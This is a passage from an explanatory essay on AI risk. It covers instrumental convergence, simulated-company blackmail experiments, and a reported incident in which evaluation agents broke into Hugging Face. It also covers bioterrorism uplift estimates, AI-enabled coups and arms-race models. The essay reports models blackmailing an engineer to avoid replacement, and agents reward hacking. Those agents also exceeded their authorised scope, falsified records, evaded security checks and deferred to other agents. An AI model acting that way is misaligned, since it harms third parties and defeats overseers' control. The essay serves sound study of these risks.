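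Critics disputed the conclusion well before today's models existed. Among those in the survey, Jenkins held that a machine will act against people only if someone programs it to value itself above them, though she considered AGI a real concern. Whitby argued that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people, and that the most intelligent people in history had not consistently gained the most authority. Bryson expected AGI to be no more dangerous than other technologies.

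Instrumental convergence is a direct answer to Jenkins. The paperclip machine does not need to value itself to avoid being switched off, since it makes no paperclips while it is off. Whitby's historical point is harder to dismiss, because the argument depends on intelligence bringing power. Still, the gap in ability between the cleverest people and everyone else is small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and people cannot copy themselves. Bryson's comparison is fair for mistakes and careless organisations, but it fails for misalignment if AI systems plan around attempts to correct them, which is the point in dispute.

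Recent philosophers have mostly disputed how strong a version of the thesis is justified. Money would help with most people's plans, but it does not follow that most people will rob a bank. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, which its defenders have not established. He examines an informal argument from misalignment and a set of mathematical theorems, in particular a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and finds that neither establishes the strong version.

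J. Dmitri Gallow asked how an agent would behave if its basic desires were picked at random. According to *The Veto Variable*, he found that such desires bias the agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing any of them. As the convergence thesis would predict, the agent tends to preserve its present desires and to favour choices that leave it more options later. *The Veto Variable* therefore treats convergence as supporting evidence, but its argument does not depend on it.

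Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts. Predicting that an agent will choose the more powerful option requires ranking its options by power, which is not always possible without knowing the agent's final goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The thesis would then be less informative about the systems people can study now than about those they would be most reluctant to experiment on.

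The argument about switching an AI off has the same gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that self-preservation is useful for many goals, but points out that much stronger premises are needed to conclude that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult. An agent may have some reason to avoid shutdown but a better reason to permit it, or it may be unable to prevent shutdown.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that doomsday scenarios tend to assume a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function and no separate part of the mind that holds their values. Language models did not evolve biologically, so the comparison proves little about how AI must turn out, but it is a good reason to ask whether the systems people actually build behave like the paperclip machine.

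These criticisms defeat the claim that every capable AI will seek power over people, but not the weaker claim that some systems will tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves in some circumstances. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that such critiques don't remove the safety concern but do change what its proponents have to demonstrate. It gives a model six kinds of task based on the classic convergent goals, and a second model scores each answer between 0 and 1. Answers that score above 0.5 count as convergent reasoning. Tests like this are inexpensive and repeatable, but they measure what a model writes. A model can write about acquiring resources without being disposed to acquire any, so researchers have to let models act to find out about their dispositions.

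### Blackmail in simulated companies

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published such an experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where each could send emails on its own and read sensitive information. The companies gave the models only harmless business goals. The researchers then introduced obstacles, such as a company plan to replace the model.

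The idea came from an earlier test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which the company describes in a passage quoted in Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*. The model had access to emails implying that an engineer was about to take it offline and replace it, and that he was having an extramarital affair. It often tried to blackmail him by threatening to reveal the affair.

The larger experiment showed the problem in models from more than one company. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* reported that leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of cases under the harshest conditions. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they did so when their goals or existence were threatened. Some models also leaked secrets, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death. Anthropic's own text, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic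 Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error.

This strongly resembles instrumental convergence. Nobody had told the models to survive, yet many of them took drastic steps to avoid replacement. But the researchers had built a situation with a threat, a secret that could remove the threat, and little time, so a rate of 96% applies to that situation and not to ordinary office use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in the real world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* likewise holds that the empirical argument for catastrophic difficulty with shutdown needs substantially more evidence. For a year, a sceptic could reasonably reply that models misbehave in scenarios that researchers have written for them.

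### The Hugging Face incident

During a test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told the agents to do this.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately and, in this test, without internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI says that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that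 agents discussed with one another during the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They read the messages the agents sent each other and the agents' "reasoning", the text that a model writes before it acts. This text is their main evidence for claims about what an agent believed or wanted.

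On the night of 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. They divided up the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

By then they had a way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer, and on 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. The attack involved over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

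The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July and connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

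Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one label. The systems labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, but their wider reading of the messages also suggested that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked.

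The agents understood the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue, noting that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records, apparently as small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. Agents often wrote about evading automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

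The investigation has serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. They could not query the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from records of the message board, but the account of motives is weaker.

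OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create such message boards since at least May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

### Misaligned goals, excessive zeal or a bad test

One could describe the incident as a bad test. OpenAI gave powerful agents impossible tasks, let some of them run for days and switched off protections that its customers' versions have. It later measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests. If it had, it would have alerted the company's security staff more than a day before the break-in.

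An internal team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This fits the pattern Perrow described. Thousands of agents shared infrastructure that let them interact in ways nobody had planned, and the people who saw one part of the problem were not responsible for judging the whole.

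A bad test gave the agents the opportunity, but it does not explain why so many took it. OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join. Others vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. If circumstances alone had determined the behaviour, the agents should all have behaved alike.

Another reading is that the agents were over-zealous. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. The evidence about the scorer fits this reading. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set them, and there is no sign that they were trying to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI for good.

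But an overzealous agent can also be misaligned. The agents were instructed to use one particular weakness and told that any other approach would fail. An agent that works for days to make a forbidden approach look legitimate is pursuing a passing grade instead of the task its developer set. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, the same fault as in the boat race, and says that increasingly complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced it. This was misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, which counts an AI as misaligned if it knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. It differs from the misalignment in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, where an AI has a lasting goal of its own and works towards it in every situation.

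Many agents did not keep to the goal of passing their own task. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face would harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one carried on as though someone with authority had given permission. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training agents to collaborate in other settings might explain such behaviour. An AI that adopts the goals of whoever addresses it most urgently is a different problem from an AI with fixed and alien goals, and may need a different remedy. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

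The incident is mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, including the break-ins. The incident gives less support to their prediction of self-preservation, because agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances or end their runs, since the results might help others. One agent with a large budget left agreed to stop early and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

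A defender of the thesis can explain this by arguing that survival is only useful to an agent that still expects to achieve something by surviving, and these agents thought they had already failed. The explanation is plausible, but it supports the critics' point that whether an AI will protect itself depends on what it is trying to do, so nobody can predict it from intelligence alone.

The cause of the behaviour remains unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a full inquiry would have to settle, including whether specific training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI has published a partial answer about its own training, but Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company did not cover the question.

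### How far this is from a catastrophe

Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and it did much less damage than the flash crash of 2010. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a way to judge how far such incidents are from an existential catastrophe by dividing the route into stages. An AI must first do something dangerous that has real effects, and those effects must spread widely. People must then fail to stop them, the result must be a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and the survivors must be unable to recover. Each transition needs its own evidence. Humans live all over the world in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

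By this measure, the agents reached the stage of real effects and began to spread them, but got no further. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. The group was also capable of less than its size suggests, since agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. But people were only partly responsible for ending the attack. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was.

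The blackmail experiments are even further from a catastrophe. They took place in simulated companies, and blackmailing one engineer is a much smaller act than controlling a country. But they add evidence that models from several developers may harm a person to avoid being replaced. An AI that did this with much greater abilities could be much harder for people to stop.

OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the break-in, called the incident a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, giving a personal view, says it may be the last one people get. The published evidence does not settle whether that is true. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, and their aims may have been limited partly because nothing larger was within their reach. If Tarsney is right that agents are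 most strongly drawn to power when they could gain nearly all of it, even well-run experiments on weaker systems could miss the most dangerous behaviour.

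## Misuse: people who use AI to kill or to seize power

OpenAI could treat what its agents did to Hugging Face as a fault and try to train them not to do it. If it and every other developer succeeded, AI systems would reliably do what their users want, but some users want to kill people or seize power. Grey and Segerie point out that in a case of misuse, the AI may work exactly as its makers designed it. They worry that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money.

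The kind of danger depends on how much power the person already has. A loner or a terrorist group might use AI to kill far more people than they could without it. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might use it to take control of a country, because AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who would have refused.

### Motive and ability

Killing a great many people takes both motive and ability. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that few people have ever had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting, but usually lacks the skill and discipline for anything much larger.

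There have been exceptions. Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, the cult had turned to sarin after several failed attempts to make biological agents. A skilled group that plainly wanted to kill could not make a biological weapon work, so lack of ability has probably prevented some attacks.

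Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He expects a model to go beyond reciting facts and guide an ordinary person through a process that takes weeks or months and would otherwise go wrong, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer problem.

### Counting the people who could do it

The risk of a successful attack depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. If N people try in a year, and each independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. As long as the risk is small, this is close to N × p. Suppose 50 people try each year and each has one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. The yearly risk is then about one in 1,000. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 5,000, the risk becomes about one in 100. If another 50 people also try because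 the odds are better, it becomes about one in 50.

Righetti makes a fuller calculation for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He estimates how many people have the relevant education and money, what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, and how many of those could still do it in the real world, where the police or a DNA supplier might stop them. He then estimates how many would try, how likely the virus is to kill at least 10,000 people, and how many people would die in that case.

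He compares the situation in 2025 with a hypothetical one in which AI has passed two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who succeed in making an influenza virus within three months. The second is that AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The figures below assume no new safeguards, with 90% intervals in brackets.

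| Righetti's estimates | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to about 10%. Nearly all the people who would gain the ability lack a doctorate in laboratory biology. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with such a doctorate and enough money, but 20 million other science and engineering graduates, so even a modest improvement in the graduates' abilities adds many potential attackers. He thinks these graduates are less likely than the biologists to try, so the risk rises only sevenfold while the number of able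 people rises elevenfold.

The number of people willing to try is the weakest part of the calculation. Righetti guesses that about 0.3 in a million of the biologists capable of it would try in a given year, but he thinks the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and he rates the public evidence for it as low. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work, and their own median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their rough agreement with him is not independent confirmation, because they were commenting on his model.

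Most of these epidemics would also fall short of Sotala and Yampolskiy's threshold for a catastrophe. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, and only the top of that range reaches the threshold. Worse outcomes are possible, and estimates based on natural epidemics depend heavily on a small chance of one that kills more than 100 million people. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths also rises to 50,000 a year if AI helps attackers discover new viruses as well.

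Extinction would probably take something more exotic. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Other organisms might be unable to break them down, so they could spread without limit and in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 could help someone create them. He also says scientists are quite uncertain about whether anyone could make such organisms and what they would do.

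### A trial with novices

Righetti's scenario depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Tests of what a model knows about biology do not measure this directly, because a novice may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. Researchers can learn more by giving some people the AI, giving similar people only the internet, and watching both groups work.

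Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. Righetti was one of the senior authors. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological answers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

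Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference is no evidence that AI helped or hindered them. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though chance could plausibly explain that gap. AI users also got further through the tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

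Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it, although they used the model to estimate an 86% probability of some improvement. They chose this analysis after the trial had turned out to be too small for its original purpose, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

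The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but fewer did, and at the actual completion rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%. Righetti drew partly on surveys of such people, so his estimates of what novices can do may also be too high.

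The result is far below his laboratory threshold. If about 1% of graduates could make a virus without AI, as he assumes, a 1.4-fold improvement would add 0.4 percentage points, and his scenario requires an increase of ten. But his threshold concerns a complete process over three months, whereas these participants had eight weeks and worked on separate tasks, some simplified. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also mention newer biology models that make fewer errors with genetic sequences, which matters because wrong sequences were one of the participants' main problems.

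### What the developers measured

Anthropic's own tests were more worrying. According to Amodei, they indicated in mid-2025 that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling is consistent with the trial, but a tripling is above its interval for a typical task. The two results need not conflict, because uplift depends on who takes part, which task they do and how long they have. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find uplift hard to quantify because biological data are uncertain and hands-on skill plays a role.

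Anthropic took the precaution of releasing Claude Opus 4 and several later models under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that includes a separate program for detecting and blocking answers about biological weapons. Amodei says tests showed that these models were getting close to the point where they might begin to pose a risk. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help a graduate with no biology degree through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

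Amodei runs the company whose models he describes, and its tests are an important part of his evidence. The precaution is still reasonable, since the first proof of serious uplift might be an attack. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths per year in his scenario at about $100 billion, which would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. He concludes that an AI that crossed his thresholds would probably need targeted safeguards, even though an epidemic in any given year would remain unlikely.

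### Skill, materials and patience

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to biological weapons, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and can hardly put into words. The trial partly supports this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading about it. AI users also lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

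But the trial also gives a reason to doubt that tacit skill is such a strong barrier. Experts had assumed that growing cells would be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. Hong and colleagues say this result challenges that assumption. If more of the necessary skills are like this, novices are closer to success than Righetti's sceptics suppose, even without help from AI.

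Materials are another obstacle. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a terrorist would have to build one and order supplies without attracting attention, so their trial did not test this obstacle. Amodei replies that controls on materials have gaps, citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal rule required such companies to screen their orders. Mandatory screening would make attacks harder with or without AI, and Amodei supports it in addition to safeguards on the models.

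Amodei thinks the best objection is that biological attacks may not appeal to violent loners, because they could easily infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people, and do not resemble the military fantasies that many such people have. The attacks also take patience. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people who would otherwise soon give up. AI users in the trial succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which is a small sign that it can.

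Amodei answers this objection by pointing to ideological terrorists who prepared for a long time, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and he adds that a rare motive only has to arise once. The second point is true, but it would hold even if the risk were one in a million. The case for worry needs an estimate of how often willing people appear, and Righetti's model lacks good evidence for one. Amodei himself thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he expects a serious risk to build up over a few years and millions of users.

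### Attack against defence

AI can also help defenders, so more capable attackers will not necessarily cause more harm. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, but better vaccines halve the deaths from each successful attack, the expected number of deaths stays the same. The balance depends on which side gains more from the same technology and which side gains first.

Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and deliver it to huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely fast, much of the damage happens first. AI may speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to be vaccinated. Defences such as air purification and monitoring for new diseases could reduce the attackers' advantage if governments paid for them before an attack.

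A cyberattacker needs no laboratory or manual skill, because the work is all done on computers, where AI already operates. Amodei says AI-led attacks have happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, and Anthropic reported one such campaign in November 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face is further evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks, and a criminal who wanted a similar break-in might need to do little more than ask an AI to attempt it.

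So far, the clearest evidence that AI helps attackers comes from cybersecurity, the field where mass deaths are least likely. Stealing a database kills nobody, and even an attack on a hospital or a power grid would be unlikely to kill as many people as a pandemic. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software, then copy a repair to millions of machines. Amodei is therefore more hopeful that defence can keep up, but attackers can still exploit a weakness in any organisation that is slow to install the repair.

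Developers can also limit attacks by controlling their models. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters have held up well against attempts to bypass them, and that for some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. But nothing required companies to have such filters when he wrote, and a competitor could save money by removing them. The terrorists with the stolen model could also run it without a filter.

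### Power without people who can refuse

Causing a pandemic takes only a few people, but seizing a country normally takes thousands. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decrees, and engineers have to keep the power running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn someone. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because units ordered to move against the Russian parliament did not attack it.

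Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without persuading many people, if the army and civil service consisted largely of obedient machines. They also warn of secret loyalties. An AI's builders could train it to pass its safety tests and serve the public until they told it to act for them. Democracies would be vulnerable too, because their safeguards also depend on people who refuse illegal orders.

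Before setting misuse aside, Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned that the groups in control of AGIs could use them to plan military operations or political takeovers, and that automation could transfer ever more wealth and power to the machines' owners. They did not consider the part of this danger that comes from replacing human soldiers with machines.

Amodei is probably more worried about this than about terrorism. He describes several tools that an aspiring dictator could combine:

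- swarms of autonomous drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen
- surveillance that reads all electronic communication and finds dissent before it spreads
- personalised propaganda from an AI that has known its user for years
- strategic advice on diplomacy, war and how to use the other tools

He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance. Next he lists democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including by implication his own. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, which fits his company's business, since Anthropic has supplied AI to US defence and intelligence agencies. But he also wants limits on how democracies use AI at home. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people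 could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

There is far less evidence for this argument than for biological uplift. No trial has measured how much AI helps someone stage a coup, and no government has replaced its army with machines. Drones matter a great deal in Ukraine, but Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. The argument depends on a plausible account of why coups fail and on a forecast that AI will be able to replace the people who make them fail. If governments keep humans in most positions that matter, or AI remains unreliable outside routine work, a plotter will still need human help.

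A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter could not easily use humans to control the AI at the same time. This risk might deter a cautious general, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control of the AI, which would be no better for everyone else. Progress in alignment would make the plot safer for the plotter, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung feared a similar effect on misuse in general.

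Another objection is that rival states would have AI too, and could build their own drones, improve their computer defences or threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei answers that such defences need comparably powerful AI, which rivals may lack if one developer's lead widens during a fast takeoff. He is also unsure that nuclear deterrence would survive, because an AI might find submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. Even if several powers could hold each other off, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own.

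A seizure of power could be more serious than its death toll suggests, because a dictatorship that no longer needed its subjects' cooperation could last much longer than earlier ones. People can recover from most epidemics, even terrible ones, but a global and permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe in the wider sense even if everyone survived.

If AI replaces soldiers who might refuse illegal orders, developers could try to restore that check by training the AI to refuse them too. The trainers would then have to decide when it should disobey the person in command. If they all work for one company or one ruler, someone plotting to seize power may be among them. Outsiders would therefore need to inspect the training and test the finished system for hidden loyalties, and several people in separate institutions would have to approve any use of force.

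## Arms races: competition that makes developers take risks

A developer that fears losing to a rival may skip inspecting its AI for hidden loyalties because the inspection takes time. Such a race harms nobody by itself, but it increases other risks. A laboratory in a hurry is more likely to release a system that behaves in unintended ways, or to leave its model where a terrorist can steal it. A race between states could also cause a war, because a government that expects a rival to build an unbeatable AI has a reason to attack before the rival finishes.

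### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) turns this worry into a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

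Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

Suppose two teams have total enmity (e = 1), and both know that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5. If both take full precautions, the leader scores −0.2, the follower scores −0.5, and the world gets a safe AI. But this outcome is worth nothing to the follower. If it cut its safety to 0.6, it would score −0.1 and win, with a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. The leader can regain first place by cutting its own safety to just under 0.9, the follower can then cut again, and so on until the follower takes no precautions at all.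 The follower then scores 0.5, and the leader must cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and ties go to the leader). The more capable team still wins, but the chance of disaster is 0.7, even though neither team wanted one.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example fell to 0.5, the leader would choose safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster would drop to 0.4. The follower could then win only by choosing safety of 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth the same (0.6 × 0.5).

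Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. With total enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position gains only a small chance of winning from each precaution it drops, whereas a leader that can see a rival right behind it knows it must drop some to stay ahead. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability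 matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

Total enmity is an extreme assumption. If the disaster is human extinction, few people would think a rival's safe AI just as bad, and in the model less enmity always means less risk. But the model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe they are, and a team that overestimates its own safety could take larger risks than it means to. The model leaves out customers, governments and small accidents that might warn the teams in time. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts, but it helps explain how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, and what might reduce the risk: trust between rivals, mergers, joint projects and agreements to take more precautions.

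### The case for racing

Some people doubt that their rivals will cooperate, and conclude that the better side should try to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view before they reject it. It rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough for complete world domination.
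- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Other countries are racing to build AGI, or soon will be.

The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to dominate the world permanently. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, known for a widely read forecast about AI, wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Amodei also believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the cooperation he wants as mainly an alliance of democracies, which would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies.

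Supporters of racing also want AGI sooner because it could cure diseases and make people richer. They argue that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and could use them as assistants. Finally, they argue that if AI systems start to improve themselves, even a small lead could quickly become decisive.

A company can argue that a careful developer should build advanced AI before a careless one does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei denies that Anthropic aims to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He says it wants to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because they compete for the same staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

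If Amodei is right, precautions can help a company compete, whereas in the race model they only slow it down. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is pulling its rivals into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence. This would do more harm than good if even the best safety practices are not good enough.

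### The case against racing

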